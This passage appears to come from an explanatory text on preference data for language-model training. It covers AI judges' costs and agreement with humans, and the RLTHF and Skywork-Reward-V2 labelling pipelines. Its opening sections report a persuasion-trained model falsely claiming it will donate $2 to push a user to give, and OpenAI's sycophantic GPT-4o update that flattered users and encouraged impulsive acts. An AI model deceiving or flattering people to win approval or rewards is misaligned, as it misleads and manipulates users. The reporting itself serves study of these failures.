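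One example from the persuasion data shows a danger of training on outcomes. The simulated user thanks the model for information about a charity. The rejected reply is "You're welcome!" The chosen reply begins "I think I will donate $2" and asks the user to do the same. A language model has no money to donate, but the reward counted only the user's donation, so it did not penalize the false statement. Wang and colleagues warn that people could misuse such systems to manipulate others.

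### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was much more sycophantic than the last. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

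OpenAI explained how this happened in a fuller account on May 2. The company trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

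A made-up example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering reply, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points above the correction. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the main signal 1 − w, the correction leads by

(1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w.

The correction is still 0.4 points ahead with a weight of 20%, but at 40% flattery leads by 0.2 points, so training favours it.

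OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. None of its standard tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of immediate approval that the update had added to the training.

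OpenAI's account doesn't prove that the thumbs data caused the flattery, because the company made several changes at once and doesn't report their separate effects. The explanation is still plausible, since hired annotators also tend to favour replies that agree with the user.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure (the experiment on Chai ran for 30 days), and people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

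### What AI judges cost

To get a preference label from a language model, developers give it instructions, the prompt and two numbered replies, then ask which reply is better. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes computing the label from the probabilities the model assigns to the answers "1" and "2". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives a 75% preference for the first reply. The label therefore shows how strong the preference is, which a human annotator would have to rate separately. The instructions can be as detailed as those for people, and the model can write out its reasoning before it answers.

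AI labels are much cheaper than human ones. GPT-4o's judgements for the Tülu 3 data cost $10,000, or less than 4 cents per prompt, including scores for several replies to each. At 50 cents per label, one human comparison per prompt would have cost about $135,000.

Some projects may not need an AI judge. Geng and colleagues labelled their Qwen pairs by assuming that the larger model's reply was better, and this rule matched GPT-4o's labels 80.5% of the time. DPO gave a similar average score with either set of labels (63.4 with the rule and 62.9 with GPT-4o), but GPT-4o's labels produced a better score on TruthfulQA (62.4 compared with 57.7).

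Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. That figure comes from different replies and an older judge, so it doesn't show that model size predicts human preferences better than an AI judge does. The size rule works only when the two models clearly differ in ability. Curci and colleagues got better results from data in which an AI judge had compared individual replies.

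### Agreement and shared mistakes

In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared how six language models and three doctoral students labelled 300 pairs of Chinese replies.

| Who labelled the pair | Lowest agreement | Average | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 76.7% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| A person and an AI judge | 74.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Two AI judges | 89.6% | 92.7% | 96.0% |

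On average, a person agreed with an AI judge slightly more often than with another person. Jin and colleagues conclude that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences.

The AI judges may also agree so often because they make the same mistakes. If every pair had one right answer and all mistakes were independent, the first two averages would imply that people are right 87.7% of the time and AI judges 93.6%. Two AI judges would then agree on 0.936² + 0.064² = 88% of pairs, but they agreed on almost 93%. This estimate is rough, because the students could also answer "tie", which lowers their agreement, and some pairs were harder than others. If the judges do share mistakes, a majority vote among them will leave those mistakes in the data.

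Judges tend to give higher scores to the reply in a particular position. To reduce this bias, Jin and colleagues had each judge score every pair twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and averaged the results. This can't remove a bias toward features of the text itself, such as a preference for long or confident replies.

The judges scored replies with a simple rubric, a written list of criteria, that gave equal weight to relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness. The weights can decide which reply wins. Suppose a judge scores bread reply B at 5 for relevance, correctness and clarity but 2 for completeness, and reply D at 5 for everything except correctness, which gets 1. B wins with an average of 4.25 to D's 4. If the judge lowers B's clarity to 3, D wins despite its error about boiling water. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some fields, such as medicine, may call for more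 weight on correctness.

### Sending only doubtful pairs to people

AI judges and people can divide the work. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the labels that an AI judge probably got wrong:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and the team trains a reward model on its labels.
2. An algorithm sorts the pairs by how far the reward model scores the chosen reply above the rejected one.
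3. If the chosen reply has a large lead, the label stays. If the rejected reply leads by a wide margin, the algorithm reverses the label. People label some of the doubtful pairs, starting with those closest to being reversed.
4. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, then repeats the process.

The human labels would have little influence among so many AI labels, so the algorithm repeats each human label several times in the training data. It also leaves out some of the less certain AI labels. On Anthropic's conversations, five rounds of human labelling raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% with these two adjustments, but only to 75.8% without them.

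The team then used the reward model to label the full datasets for DPO. The table shows the trained models' win rates against the SFT model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Labels | Anthropic's conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling 6–7% of pairs at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a targeted 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
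| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Human labels were much more useful on doubtful pairs than on random ones. The targeted method even did better than a full set of human labels, probably because it removed some errors in those labels.

Results with real annotators may be worse. The human labels came from existing datasets, and the final reward model correctly predicted 91.8% of the labels on new pairs from Anthropic's conversations. Anthropic's own reward model had matched its annotators' choices 74% of the time at best, so the labels in this test were probably more consistent than annotators' raw choices. Annotators who saw only the doubtful pairs would also face harder decisions than usual.

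### What people add when they check the facts

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined human and AI labels on a much larger scale, with 40 million comparisons collected from public datasets. In eight rounds covering about a million pairs, people verified some labels, and AI judges labelled other pairs after seeing similar ones that people had checked. To concentrate each round on the reward model's weaknesses, the system looked for up to eight pairs similar to each verified pair the model got wrong, but only one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. Reward models and AI judges then filtered the remaining data without human help.

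The process kept 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the new model's average to 88.6. Yeh and Li had found that reversing labels usually did harm, so the benefit probably depends on how reliably a project can identify wrong labels.

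Liu and colleagues tested several ways of cleaning the first-round data to measure what people contributed. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Another experiment varied the resources available to the human annotators.

| What annotators could use | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
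| The conversation and two replies | 71.4 |
| The same, with guidelines for each pair | 72.1 |
| The same, with search engines, AI assistants and other tools | 74.2 |

A language model wrote the guidelines, which work like a rubric for a single comparison. For replies B and D, the annotator might have to check whether each step would keep the yeast alive. The full procedure required a web search for factual claims and a test run for code.

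People who only read two replies and picked one hardly improved the data. The gain of 0.4 points could be chance, because the three sets of pairs in the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. Most of the benefit came when annotators had the means to check the replies. The choice of benchmarks may partly explain this, since several test whether a reward model recognises correct answers, which depends less on taste. Annotators could also consult AI assistants as long as they made the final decision themselves, so their labels were not purely human.

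### Which judgements developers still pay for

The leading developers don't publish what annotation they buy, but research from 2026 shows that projects still hire people for two kinds of judgement. One is judgement about values, which Zhang and colleagues paid annotators to provide for Community Alignment. An AI judge can guess what people in India or Italy would prefer, but checking the guess requires asking them. A judge built from a language model may also share the secular leaning that their study found in such models.

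The other concerns specialist knowledge. In the EuroExec test of business advice, experts usually ranked a human answer above those of all the leading models. A model that can't yet write the best answer to such a question may also fail to identify it as the best.
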